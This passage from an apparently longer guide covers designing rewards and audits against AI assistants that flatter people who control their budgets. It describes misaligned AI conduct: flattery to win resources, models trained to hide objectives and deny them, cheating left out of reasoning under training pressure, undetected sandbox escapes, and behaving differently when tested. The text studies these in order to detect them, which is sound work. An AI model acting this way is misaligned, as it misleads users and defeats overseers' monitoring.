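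The same simulation allowed the system to earn users' loyalty, on the assumption that winning loyalty through good service is fair. That assumption is reasonable for article recommendations, but flattery also wins loyalty. A developer who copied this choice for a companion app would leave in place the incentive that matters most there, which is the incentive to flatter users.

### Charging for resources

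A developer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the assistant receives a larger budget. Any penalty above 0.5 is enough to make candour the higher-scoring option. With a penalty of 0.6, for example, the budget is worth 0.9 to the assistant instead of 1.5, and candour scores higher, 0.98 to 0.95.

The natural charge is what the money would have achieved elsewhere, since the assistant then gains only when the company does, but this can be too low to prevent flattery. If the best alternative use is worth 0.3, a charge of 0.3 leaves the budget worth 1.2 to the assistant, which still does better by flattering. To prevent flattery, the company must charge more than the money is worth elsewhere, and the assistant will then stop making some requests that it should make. With a charge of 0.5, it would not ask for a budget that would add 0.4, though the company would gain 0.1 by granting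 it. The loss could be larger for small, useful permissions, such as access to one more spreadsheet, if the developer sets a single charge for everything.

Developers who can't list every resource might prefer a general penalty on gaining power, meaning anything that expands what the system could do. This would cover resources missing from the list, but like a penalty on specific resources, it would penalize budgets won by honest argument as much as those won by flattery. It would also miss subscriptions and viewing time, which benefit the operator without making the system more capable.

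Other methods penalise side effects in general. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt distinguish their own approach from these methods because the methods discourage a system from changing parts of the world whatever its reason. Such methods are a poor fit for an adviser, since a candid review may lead the manager to abandon the warehouse, which is a big change, while a flattering one lets the plan go ahead. A penalty on change could therefore make flattery more attractive, depending on what the developer takes as the normal course of events.

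### Making candour a condition

In the example, the assistant gives up 0.3 of reward on a review by flattering. A bonus of more than 0.15 for candid reviews would make candour earn more overall, but the same bonus would be too small if the budget were worth more. A better approach is to have a checker examine every review and to give no reward for a review that fails, either now or from any budget that follows. The table assumes that the checker catches 70% of flattering reviews and passes every candid one.

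| Value of the budget | 1.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid review with a bonus of 0.2 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Flattering review, no bonus | 1.25 | 1.75 | 5.50 |
| Candid review under the condition | 1.10 | 1.30 | 2.80 |
| Flattering review under the condition | 0.38 | 0.53 | 1.65 |

Flattery scores higher than candour under the bonus once the budget is valuable enough, but under the condition candour scores higher at any budget value, because a failed review loses more when the budget is worth more. Flattery raises the chance of getting the budget from 0.2 to 0.5, so a checker that catches at least 60% of flattering reviews cancels the advantage whatever the budget is worth. The condition has to cover the later benefit, because if a failed review loses only its present benefit and the assistant keeps the budget, flattery again scores higher when the budget is worth more than about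 2.2.

Han and colleagues suggested a similar condition for heart reactions, but theirs used a helpfulness score learned from people's preferences. Such scores are a weak test of candour. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that two forms of sycophancy, including biased feedback on users' work, increased as a model was trained to score well on the preference model that Anthropic used for Claude 2. Some sycophancy existed before this training, so removing the bad incentive would not have removed all of it.

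A checker needs some other source of truth, such as a list of known flaws in each practice plan. It can also test whether an assistant changes its view to suit the user. *Pander Score* (2026) tested 18 models, measuring how much each model's stated confidence in a claim shifts with the opinion implied by the user's question. Among current flagships, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from about zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to +28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. All the models became much more likely to go along with doubtful claims when the prompt was an instruction rather than conversation, so developers should test the kinds of prompts the assistant will get in use.

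Rewarding a low score is not enough, because an assistant that calls the warehouse plan thorough no matter who asks would also score zero. The measure doesn't yet cover longer conversations, where a user may push back several times. It would work best alongside the list of flaws.

If the condition is so strict that any omission fails a review, the assistant will learn to list every trivial fault, and the manager may miss the staff costs among forty remarks about layout. The condition should cover only flaws that could change the decision. The assistant may also learn to omit things in ways the checker doesn't notice, as the simulated therapy chatbots learned to get past the filters meant to stop them.

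People flatter less when flattery has a direct cost. When *Ingratiation* charged contestants one point to change their opinion, with the prize worth five points more than the consolation payment, the share who kept the same distance from the opinion of the student in charge rose from 37% to 64%. The difference was not yet significant in the first round. In theory, a high enough cost can solve the problem completely. *A Generalized Principal-Agent Model with Lying Costs* (Hafalir and Menzies, 2022) shows that when an employee finds lying costly enough, the employer can offer the contract it would choose if it knew everything the employee knew. It also suggests that widespread incentive pay could make lying easier by signalling that nobody expects honesty.

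### Why weaker incentives can bring more honest reports

Economists have studied a version of this problem since 1993, when Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* asked what happens when a firm pays people according to a supervisor's opinion of their work. The economist Robin Hanson explains the model in *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias. A boss wants to know some number, such as how much a new warehouse will sell, and has only a rough estimate. An employee can work hard to get a better estimate. Since nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee's effort only by how close the two estimates are. The employee therefore has a reason to find out what the boss thinks and report something similar.

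A small calculation shows why weaker incentives can help. Suppose the assistant's evidence points to sales of 80 crates a day and the manager expects 120. The assistant loses *k* times the squared distance between its report and the manager's figure, and *m* times the squared distance between its report and its own evidence. Its best report is

(120*k* + 80*m*) / (*k* + *m*).

If *k* and *m* are equal, it reports 100. If the developer cuts *k* to a quarter of *m*, it reports 88. In the employee's case, though, the same cut reduces the reward for working hard to find the true figure. Prendergast shows that firms may still do best without incentive pay, because they value honest reports more than extra effort.

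Training has a similar trade-off. In the earlier example, raters preferred agreement 60% of the time, and strong training raised the model's rate of agreement from 50% to about 98%. With a penalty five times as heavy for moving away from the original model, the rate rises only to about 69%. An improvement that raters prefer 75% of the time would still reach 90% under the heavier penalty. Gentler training on ratings gives up some real quality, but it reduces the effect of a slight bias much more than the effect of a clear improvement.

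Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can get both full effort and truthful reports in Prendergast's setting. Prendergast's result is therefore better read as a warning about simple ways of paying for agreement than as a general case against incentives. Performance pay also helped in the Lyon experiment, but it went to the person giving the awards. A company could reasonably make the manager answerable for how the warehouse performs and also reduce how much the assistant gains from the manager's opinion.

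Hanson concludes from the model that a boss should hide their own view until the last possible moment. A manager can ask "what are the weaknesses of this plan?" before saying who wrote it. Hanson also notes that real bosses with yes-men instead make their opinions clear. One of his explanations is that their own bosses will judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. The manager might likewise want a favourable review to show the finance committee, in which case the company has to require hiding the author's name rather than leave the choice to the manager.

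### A sample objective

The following objective is for the company assistant in the example. Besides instructing the assistant, it describes how developers should calculate the reward and choose between versions.

1. *The assistant earns reward for reviews that help people at the company decide well. The judges are reviewers who know the subject, did not write the plan and do not depend on the assistant.* The manager's thumbs-up earns nothing. The company can still read complaints as reports of possible faults.

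2. *A review earns nothing, now or later, if it leaves out a flaw that the assistant could have found and that might change the decision, or if it misdescribes the assistant's own work.* The second half covers an assistant that says it checked the staff costs when it didn't.

3. *Reviewers score each review without knowing who wrote the plan, what that person controls or how they reacted.* This stops the reviewers from favouring an answer because it suits someone powerful.

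4. *Reviewers estimate how the advice will affect the people concerned over the next year. Later events do not change the score.* The assistant can lose reward for the warehouse's likely losses without gaining any from next month's budget.

5. *No score counts what a review does for the assistant's budget, data, permissions, tools or computing power, even if the assistant would use them to help people.* Without the last phrase, a conscientious reviewer could give credit for the five hundred extra employees. A named person keeps the list up to date as the assistant gains new functions.

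6. *The assistant may ask for a resource in a separate request that states the purpose, the expected benefit and the evidence. Someone who has not seen its conversations decides, and every grant has an end date.* This keeps a way open for justified requests without a charge that would discourage them.

7. *The assistant may be warm. Warmth earns nothing by itself and must not change what a review says about the plan.* A reviewer can test this by reading a version with the pleasantries removed.

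8. *When the assistant disagrees with someone, it briefly explains why, and that person may overrule it. The assistant loses nothing if people overrule it, drop a project on its advice or stop using it.* The first sentence follows Anderson and colleagues. The second matters because an assistant that earns reward from continuing projects would have a reason to keep bad news to itself.

9. *The operator does not use revenue, renewals, time spent or number of messages as a reward, or to choose between versions of the assistant. It does not tell the assistant to promote the operator's products or to discourage people from leaving.* The operator may still use these figures to plan its computing capacity and set its prices.

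The ninth clause is the hardest for a company to accept. Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction even when people would be better off with less. A company could follow the other eight clauses exactly and still release a flattering model if it trained several honest versions and chose the one that customers renewed most often. A company that charged a flat fee for a companion app would have less reason to prolong conversations but would still depend on renewals. Its managers would have to choose the version that was better for users even when another kept more subscribers.

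## Auditing a trained system

An assistant trained on a careful objective could still flatter managers. It might have picked up the habit from the text it was first trained on, or being liked might lead to budgets by some route nobody listed. The company therefore has to test the finished system. The company should decide what to count before anyone reads the replies, so that nobody can pick the measure on which the assistant looks best. The April 2025 GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's launch tests because none of them measured sycophancy.

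### What to measure

Ye and colleagues sorted the behaviours that researchers call sycophantic by whether a reply responds to the user's views or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or implicitly. The table shows how many of 70 papers cover each kind. Some cover several.

| | The user's claims | The user's opinions | The user's abilities | The user's feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
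| Open | Gives up a correct answer (44) | Adopts the opinion (30) | Praises the user or their work (12) | Endorses any feeling (11) |
| Implicit | Leaves an error uncorrected (11) | Selects evidence that favours the opinion (16) | Lowers its standards (1) | Avoids feedback that might hurt (5) |

A review that leaves out the warehouse's staff costs without saying so belongs in the bottom row, which researchers have studied least. Most existing tests would miss it, because they check whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The choice of test can also reverse a ranking. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of factual pushback and the least on a test of personal advice.

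Asking reviewers "is this sycophantic?" doesn't work well either. Ye and colleagues had 106 researchers rate 24 behaviours from −3 to +3. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, but implicit deference to the user scored only about 0.2, and individual researchers disagreed a lot. The reliability of one person's ratings was 0.184, on a scale where 1 means that raters agree perfectly. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability

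*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

so a company would need 18 experts to reach 0.8. It is much cheaper to give the assistant plans with known flaws and count how many it mentions.

An auditor can't check personal advice against a list of flaws. For this kind of reply, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers four measures. Three of them record whether a reply validates the user's feelings, whether it avoids giving clear guidance, and whether it accepts the user's framing of the problem. A model's score on each of these is how much more often it does this than people who answered the same questions. On 3,027 requests for advice, the 11 models tested validated the user 72% of the time, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing 88% of the time, compared with 60%.

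The fourth measure needs no human baseline. The researchers wrote 1,591 disputes from both sides and counted how often a model told both parties they were not in the wrong. Models did this in 48% of disputes on average, with rates from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model. Those models are old, so the method is more useful than the ranking. A company could apply it to a dispute between two departments, one of which controls the assistant's budget.

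### Changing one thing at a time

None of these measures shows why an assistant flatters. For that, the auditor needs paired conversations that are identical except for one fact.

Suppose the auditor has a set of practice plans, each with ten known flaws. The assistant reviews every plan in four separate conversations, one for each combination of who wrote the plan (a manager or an intern) and who decides the assistant's budget (the manager or a finance committee). Every conversation includes a statement of who decides the budget. The invented results below are the average number of flaws the assistant mentions.

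| Author of the plan | Manager decides the budget | Committee decides the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| Intern | 7.0 | 7.0 |

When the manager decides the budget, the assistant mentions three fewer flaws to the manager than to the intern. When the committee decides, the gap is only half a flaw. The part that depends on the budget is therefore

(7.0 − 4.0) − (7.0 − 6.5) = 2.5 flaws.

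The other half flaw could be due to deference to rank, or to a reasonable guess that managers want shorter reviews. An auditor who compared only managers with interns would have attributed the full difference of three flaws to the budget. The intern's row also helps the auditor check whether the assistant is more thorough with everyone whenever a conversation mentions a committee.

If flaw counts within each of the four groups have a standard deviation of 2, about 20 conversations per group give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.5 flaws at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a gap of one flaw takes about 125 conversations per group.

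The auditor should then vary whether the author seems easily led. One author might accept every figure the assistant gives, while another asks where the figures came from. The conversations shouldn't describe anyone as gullible, because the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained could single out 2% of its users without that cue. The auditor should also test the facts in combination, using eight groups to cover two kinds of author, two deciders and two temperaments. An assistant might flatter only managers who both control its budget and seem easily led, and a test that varied one fact at a time could miss this.

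Some test conversations should include pushback from the user, such as "I'm sure the staff costs are fine." Ye and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic in which Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those without pushback. Pushback may not have caused the difference, since people may push back more on subjects where Claude is already inclined to agree, but testing only single replies would still miss some of what users will see.

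### Who judges the replies

The auditor should collect the recipients' ratings, record what each recipient then grants, and have uninvolved judges rate the reviews without knowing who wrote the plan or who decides the budget.

These measures are more informative together than separately. If recipients like a review that outside judges rate poorly, the assistant is probably flattering them. If those recipients also approve more requests, the flattery is working, and further training could strengthen it. If approvals don't rise, the assistant is still sycophantic, but the budget is less likely to be the reason. Simulated managers are good enough for counting flaws, but their generosity is weak evidence of how generous real managers would be, so the evidence on grants has to come from a smaller trial with people.

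AI judges can read far more replies than people can, but their errors limit what they can measure. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and checked it on 450 examples, where it agreed with the majority of three expert annotators at least 83% of the time on each measure. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of 72% from one of 22%, but not nearly accurate enough to measure rare behaviour.

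### How many conversations to test

Suppose an assistant gives bad replies to 80% of a targeted group that makes up 2% of users, and to 1% of everyone else. Its overall rate of bad replies is

0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0258,

or about 2.6%. The auditor wants to distinguish it from an honest assistant that gives bad replies to 1% of all users. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of conversations needed with each assistant is about

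7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. This gives about 1,100 conversations per assistant.

If the auditor samples only the targeted group, the rates to compare are 80% and 1%, so about ten conversations per assistant are more than enough (an exact test needs seven). The random sample of 1,100 would contain about 22 people from the targeted group, but their bad replies would be hard to pick out among everyone else's.

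The calculation assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. If an AI judge is wrong about 17% of good replies and 17% of bad ones, it will mark 17.7% of the honest assistant's replies as bad and 18.7% of the other's. Telling those rates apart takes more than 21,000 conversations per assistant. In the targeted group, the rates would be about 18% for the honest assistant and 70% for the other, so a small sample would still be enough.

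The auditor usually doesn't know which group to sample, but can test many likely ones, such as people who control a budget, sound lonely, or have just renewed a subscription. With 20 groups and a 5% significance level for each, an honest assistant has a 64% chance of failing at least one test by luck. Dividing the 5% by 20 keeps that chance to at most 5%, and the auditor then needs about a dozen conversations per group, or 240 per assistant. That is still far fewer than 1,100, but the method works only if one of the 20 groups is the right one.

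However, a dozen conversations without a bad reply don't show that a group is safe, because they are compatible with a true rate of bad replies as high as 22%. A small sample can catch an assistant that targets a group most of the time, but ruling out occasional targeting takes a larger sample.

### Inspecting the reward model

If developers used a reward model in training, the auditor can test it in the same way. The auditor writes two reviews of the warehouse plan that are identical except that one leaves out the staff costs and adds a compliment. If the flattering review scores higher, training has favoured flattery. The auditor can then change the plan's author from an intern to a manager to see whether the reward model also favours flattering people in charge.

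This only tests for biases the auditor has thought of. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose possible biases and refine them. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured answers with redundant spacing or made-up content.

An audit should also check the human judgements used to train the reward model. In three preference datasets on advice, Cheng and colleagues found that 38% of the preferred answers validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The gap is small, but training can amplify it.

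Finding no problem in the reward model doesn't rule out instrumental ingratiation if the assistant was also rewarded for finishing long tasks. A larger budget may have helped it finish them, and inspecting the reward model wouldn't reveal that.

### Searching for a hidden objective

The tests so far assume that the assistant will show the behaviour when given the opportunity. In 2025 Anthropic researchers tried a harder case, training a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal this. Four teams tried to work out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

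Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a public version from a Llama model in three stages:

1. They trained the model on invented documents about some 50 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations.
2. They trained it on pairs of answers, favouring those that exploited more of these biases. They kept five biases out of this stage.
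3. They used an automated questioner to get confessions from the model, then trained it to conceal its objective instead.

The model also exploited the five biases it had never been rewarded for exploiting. It had apparently learned something like "do what reward models score highly" rather than a list of habits. By analogy, an assistant that learned to please whoever controls computing time might also please whoever controls data access, so an audit should include resources that were not involved in training.

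After the third stage, the model almost never confessed, even when the questioner already knew the secret. An assistant's denial that it flatters budget-holders is therefore very weak evidence that it doesn't. The model had learned to conceal its objective only in its own replies, so the researchers also had it write the user's next message or continue a text about "the assistant". In Anthropic's original exercise, the first method revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of attempts and the second in 11.4%. Both almost always failed with the public version.

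*AuditBench* compares auditing methods on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each model and made up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Ordinary conversation, plus many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
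| Ordinary conversation, plus many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Ordinary conversation, plus many replies with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Ordinary conversation, plus a version of the model altered to be more honest | 22.3% |

Ordinary conversation reliably exposed models that flattered everyone, but it rarely exposed one that praised only researchers from Anthropic and treated other people normally. That model is much closer to an assistant that flatters only budget-holders. Having the model write many user messages worked better. These included messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew whom to test. The investigator identified the behaviour this way on the two versions trained less strongly to conceal it, in 15 of 16 runs on one and 14 of 16 on the other.

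An auditor can borrow this method to find groups to test. If the auditor asks an assistant to write typical user messages and it keeps writing as managers who mention budgets, budgets probably mattered in its training. But none of the investigator's tools raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points on the models that were hardest to audit, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training in concealment.

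### Looking inside the network

Some of the tools in *AuditBench* examined a model's internal activity. A *sparse autoencoder* splits this activity into many patterns, which researchers try to match to concepts. An *activation oracle* is a second model trained to describe the activity in words.

These internal tools helped with the easier models, which had learned from documents and had weaker training in concealment. The average success rate on those models was 46.9% with internal tools, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. In one case, a sparse autoencoder revealed patterns related to AI regulation, and the investigator then found the model's bias against regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. On models with stronger training in concealment, internal tools made the results slightly worse on average. None of the tools helped find the model that praised only Anthropic's researchers.

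Auditing is difficult partly because the tools' findings can be hard to use. The model altered to be more honest often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. In the public version of Anthropic's exercise, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found a pattern that became active whenever the model exploited a bias. But the pattern also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers were unsure whether finding it would have helped a team discover the objective.

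Internal evidence would be most useful for testing a specific suspicion. Suppose an auditor finds an internal pattern that is active when the author controls the budget. The auditor could suppress it and see whether the assistant starts mentioning the staff costs. If it does, the assistant's knowledge of who controls the budget affected the review. The auditor should test praise and omissions separately, because Ye and colleagues cite work showing that researchers can turn a model's sycophantic agreement up or down independently of its praise.

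### Reading the model's reasoning

If an assistant writes "she decides my budget, so I'll leave out the staff costs", the auditor has a strong lead, which a paired test can confirm. The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence that the assistant isn't ingratiating itself, and is becoming less reliable.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular things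 out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

A current model could easily notice that a manager controls a budget and soften a review without writing down its reasoning, since this takes much less thought than a 40-minute maths problem. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect the problem to grow. They found that better initial training on text improves unwritten reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes.

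A log of an agent's actions, without its reasoning, is also not enough to show that the agent behaved well. The institute told models to escape from simulated *sandboxes*, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions. When Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This figure excludes the 64% of test runs in which it refused, and the institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

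### Keeping the audit out of training

When an auditor finds a sentence like the one about the staff costs, developers shouldn't train the model not to write it. An accident in a small training run at Google shows why. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was mistakenly affecting what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes the result, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures.

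During the training run with a penalty on the model's reasoning, words associated with cheating became 61% less common in that reasoning. But features of its solutions that indicate cheating became 26% more common, and the share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

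Suppose the model cheats 100 times early in training and mentions it in its reasoning 89 times. Later it cheats 126 times and mentions it 80 times. An auditor who reads only the reasoning would think that the model had improved slightly, but unmentioned cheating would have risen from 11 cases to 46.

The same could happen with any audit. If developers train an assistant to mention the known flaws in a set of practice plans, the auditor needs different plans and preferably a different kind of check. If a candour checker helps calculate the reward, its results aren't independent evidence that the assistant is candid. Developers can still respond to a failed audit by correcting the reward or moving the budget decision to someone else. They should then test the new version on material they haven't used before.

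Choosing between versions of a system can make an audit unreliable even without further training. Suppose a test catches a flattering assistant 80% of the time. If a company tests ten flattering versions one by one until one passes, it has an 89% chance of finding one. The company should therefore report how many versions it tested, and give the one it chooses a final test that played no part in the choice.

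### What counts as a pass

The limits in this table are examples, and a company should set its own before testing.

| Check | The assistant passes if | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws mentioned to budget-holders | The part of the gap that depends on the budget is less than 1 flaw in 10, with 95% confidence | Move the budget decision, or remove the budget's effect from the reward |
| Users who seem easily led | The same limit holds for them | Find out what those users rewarded in training |
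| Flaws that could change a decision | It leaves out none in 300 ordinary reviews | Correct the reward for candour |
| Both sides of a dispute | It tells both sides they are right in fewer than 5% of cases | Add disputes with known facts to training |
| Grants from real people | Flattering reviews raise approval by less than 20 percentage points, with 95% confidence | Let someone who hasn't seen the reviews decide |
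| Reward model | The flattering version of an answer scores higher in fewer than 5% of pairs | Correct the preference data and train again |
| Search for hidden objectives | Investigators find no favouritism in it, but do find it in a model trained to flatter budget-holders | Test the suspected group directly |
| Written reasoning | Reasoning alone can't earn a pass | Investigate any mention of a resource as a reason to please someone |

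If a result is too imprecise to pass, it counts as a failure until the company has run more conversations. Otherwise the easiest way to pass would be to run a test too small to detect anything. The limit of 300 reviews comes from the rule of thumb that if nothing goes wrong in *n* tries, the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, which here is 1%.

The search for hidden objectives includes a model with a known fault to test whether the investigators can find it, since a clean report means little if they would miss such a fault. The 20-point limit on grants comes from the earlier worked example, where flattery became worthwhile above 20 points. A company with more valuable budgets would need a lower limit.

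### False alarms

Politeness will cause many false positives. An assistant that thanks a manager warmly and then mentions every flaw in their work has done nothing wrong. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that separates *numerical* sycophancy, in which a model moves its answer towards the user's belief, from *verbal* sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance. The researchers are testing whether a supportive tone helps some people use good advice. An audit should also score content and tone separately, and an assistant should fail on tone alone only if the tone misleads people about the content.

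Some praise is deserved, so the practice plans should include some good ones, and a reviewer should check that praise rises with quality. An assistant that criticised every plan equally would pass a test that only counted the flaws it pointed out, but its reviews would be useless.

Some differences in how the system responds to different users are reasonable. A manager who says "I've already budgeted for staff" doesn't need to hear that the staff costs are missing, and someone who asks for the three biggest problems should get three. The auditor can estimate how large a gap arises by chance by running the same comparison with a fact that shouldn't matter, such as whether the author works on the second or third floor.

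There is little evidence on how often audits wrongly flag harmless models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but two harmless models are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the saboteurs had not been trained to avoid detection.

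### When the model recognises a test

An assistant that can tell it is being tested might give candid reviews only during tests. 凤凰网 reports that the institute also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored. A practice plan with ten neat flaws and a sentence about who controls the budget may well look like a test.

If the assistant recognises some of the tests, the effect looks smaller than it is. For example, if it recognises 60% of them and behaves perfectly in those, a real gap of 2.5 flaws appears as 1.0, and the auditor needs about 125 conversations per group instead of 20 to detect it. If it recognises every test, running more conversations won't reveal the gap.

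Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by using real plans from the company's files, with the names changed, and by putting budget information in an old email rather than in the request. They can also ask the assistant whether a conversation looks like a test, but its answer may be no more reliable than its denial of a hidden objective.

A better option is to experiment with the real decisions. For three months, the company could randomly choose half of its managers to set their assistants' budgets and have a committee set the rest. The assistants would know who decides, as they normally would. Outside reviewers would then list the flaws in the plans managers submitted and count how many each assistant had mentioned. Managers with important plans should get a second review before they act. The results would be noisier than those from practice plans, because real plans differ so much.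 But with real plans and budgets, the assistants would have no artificial test to recognise.
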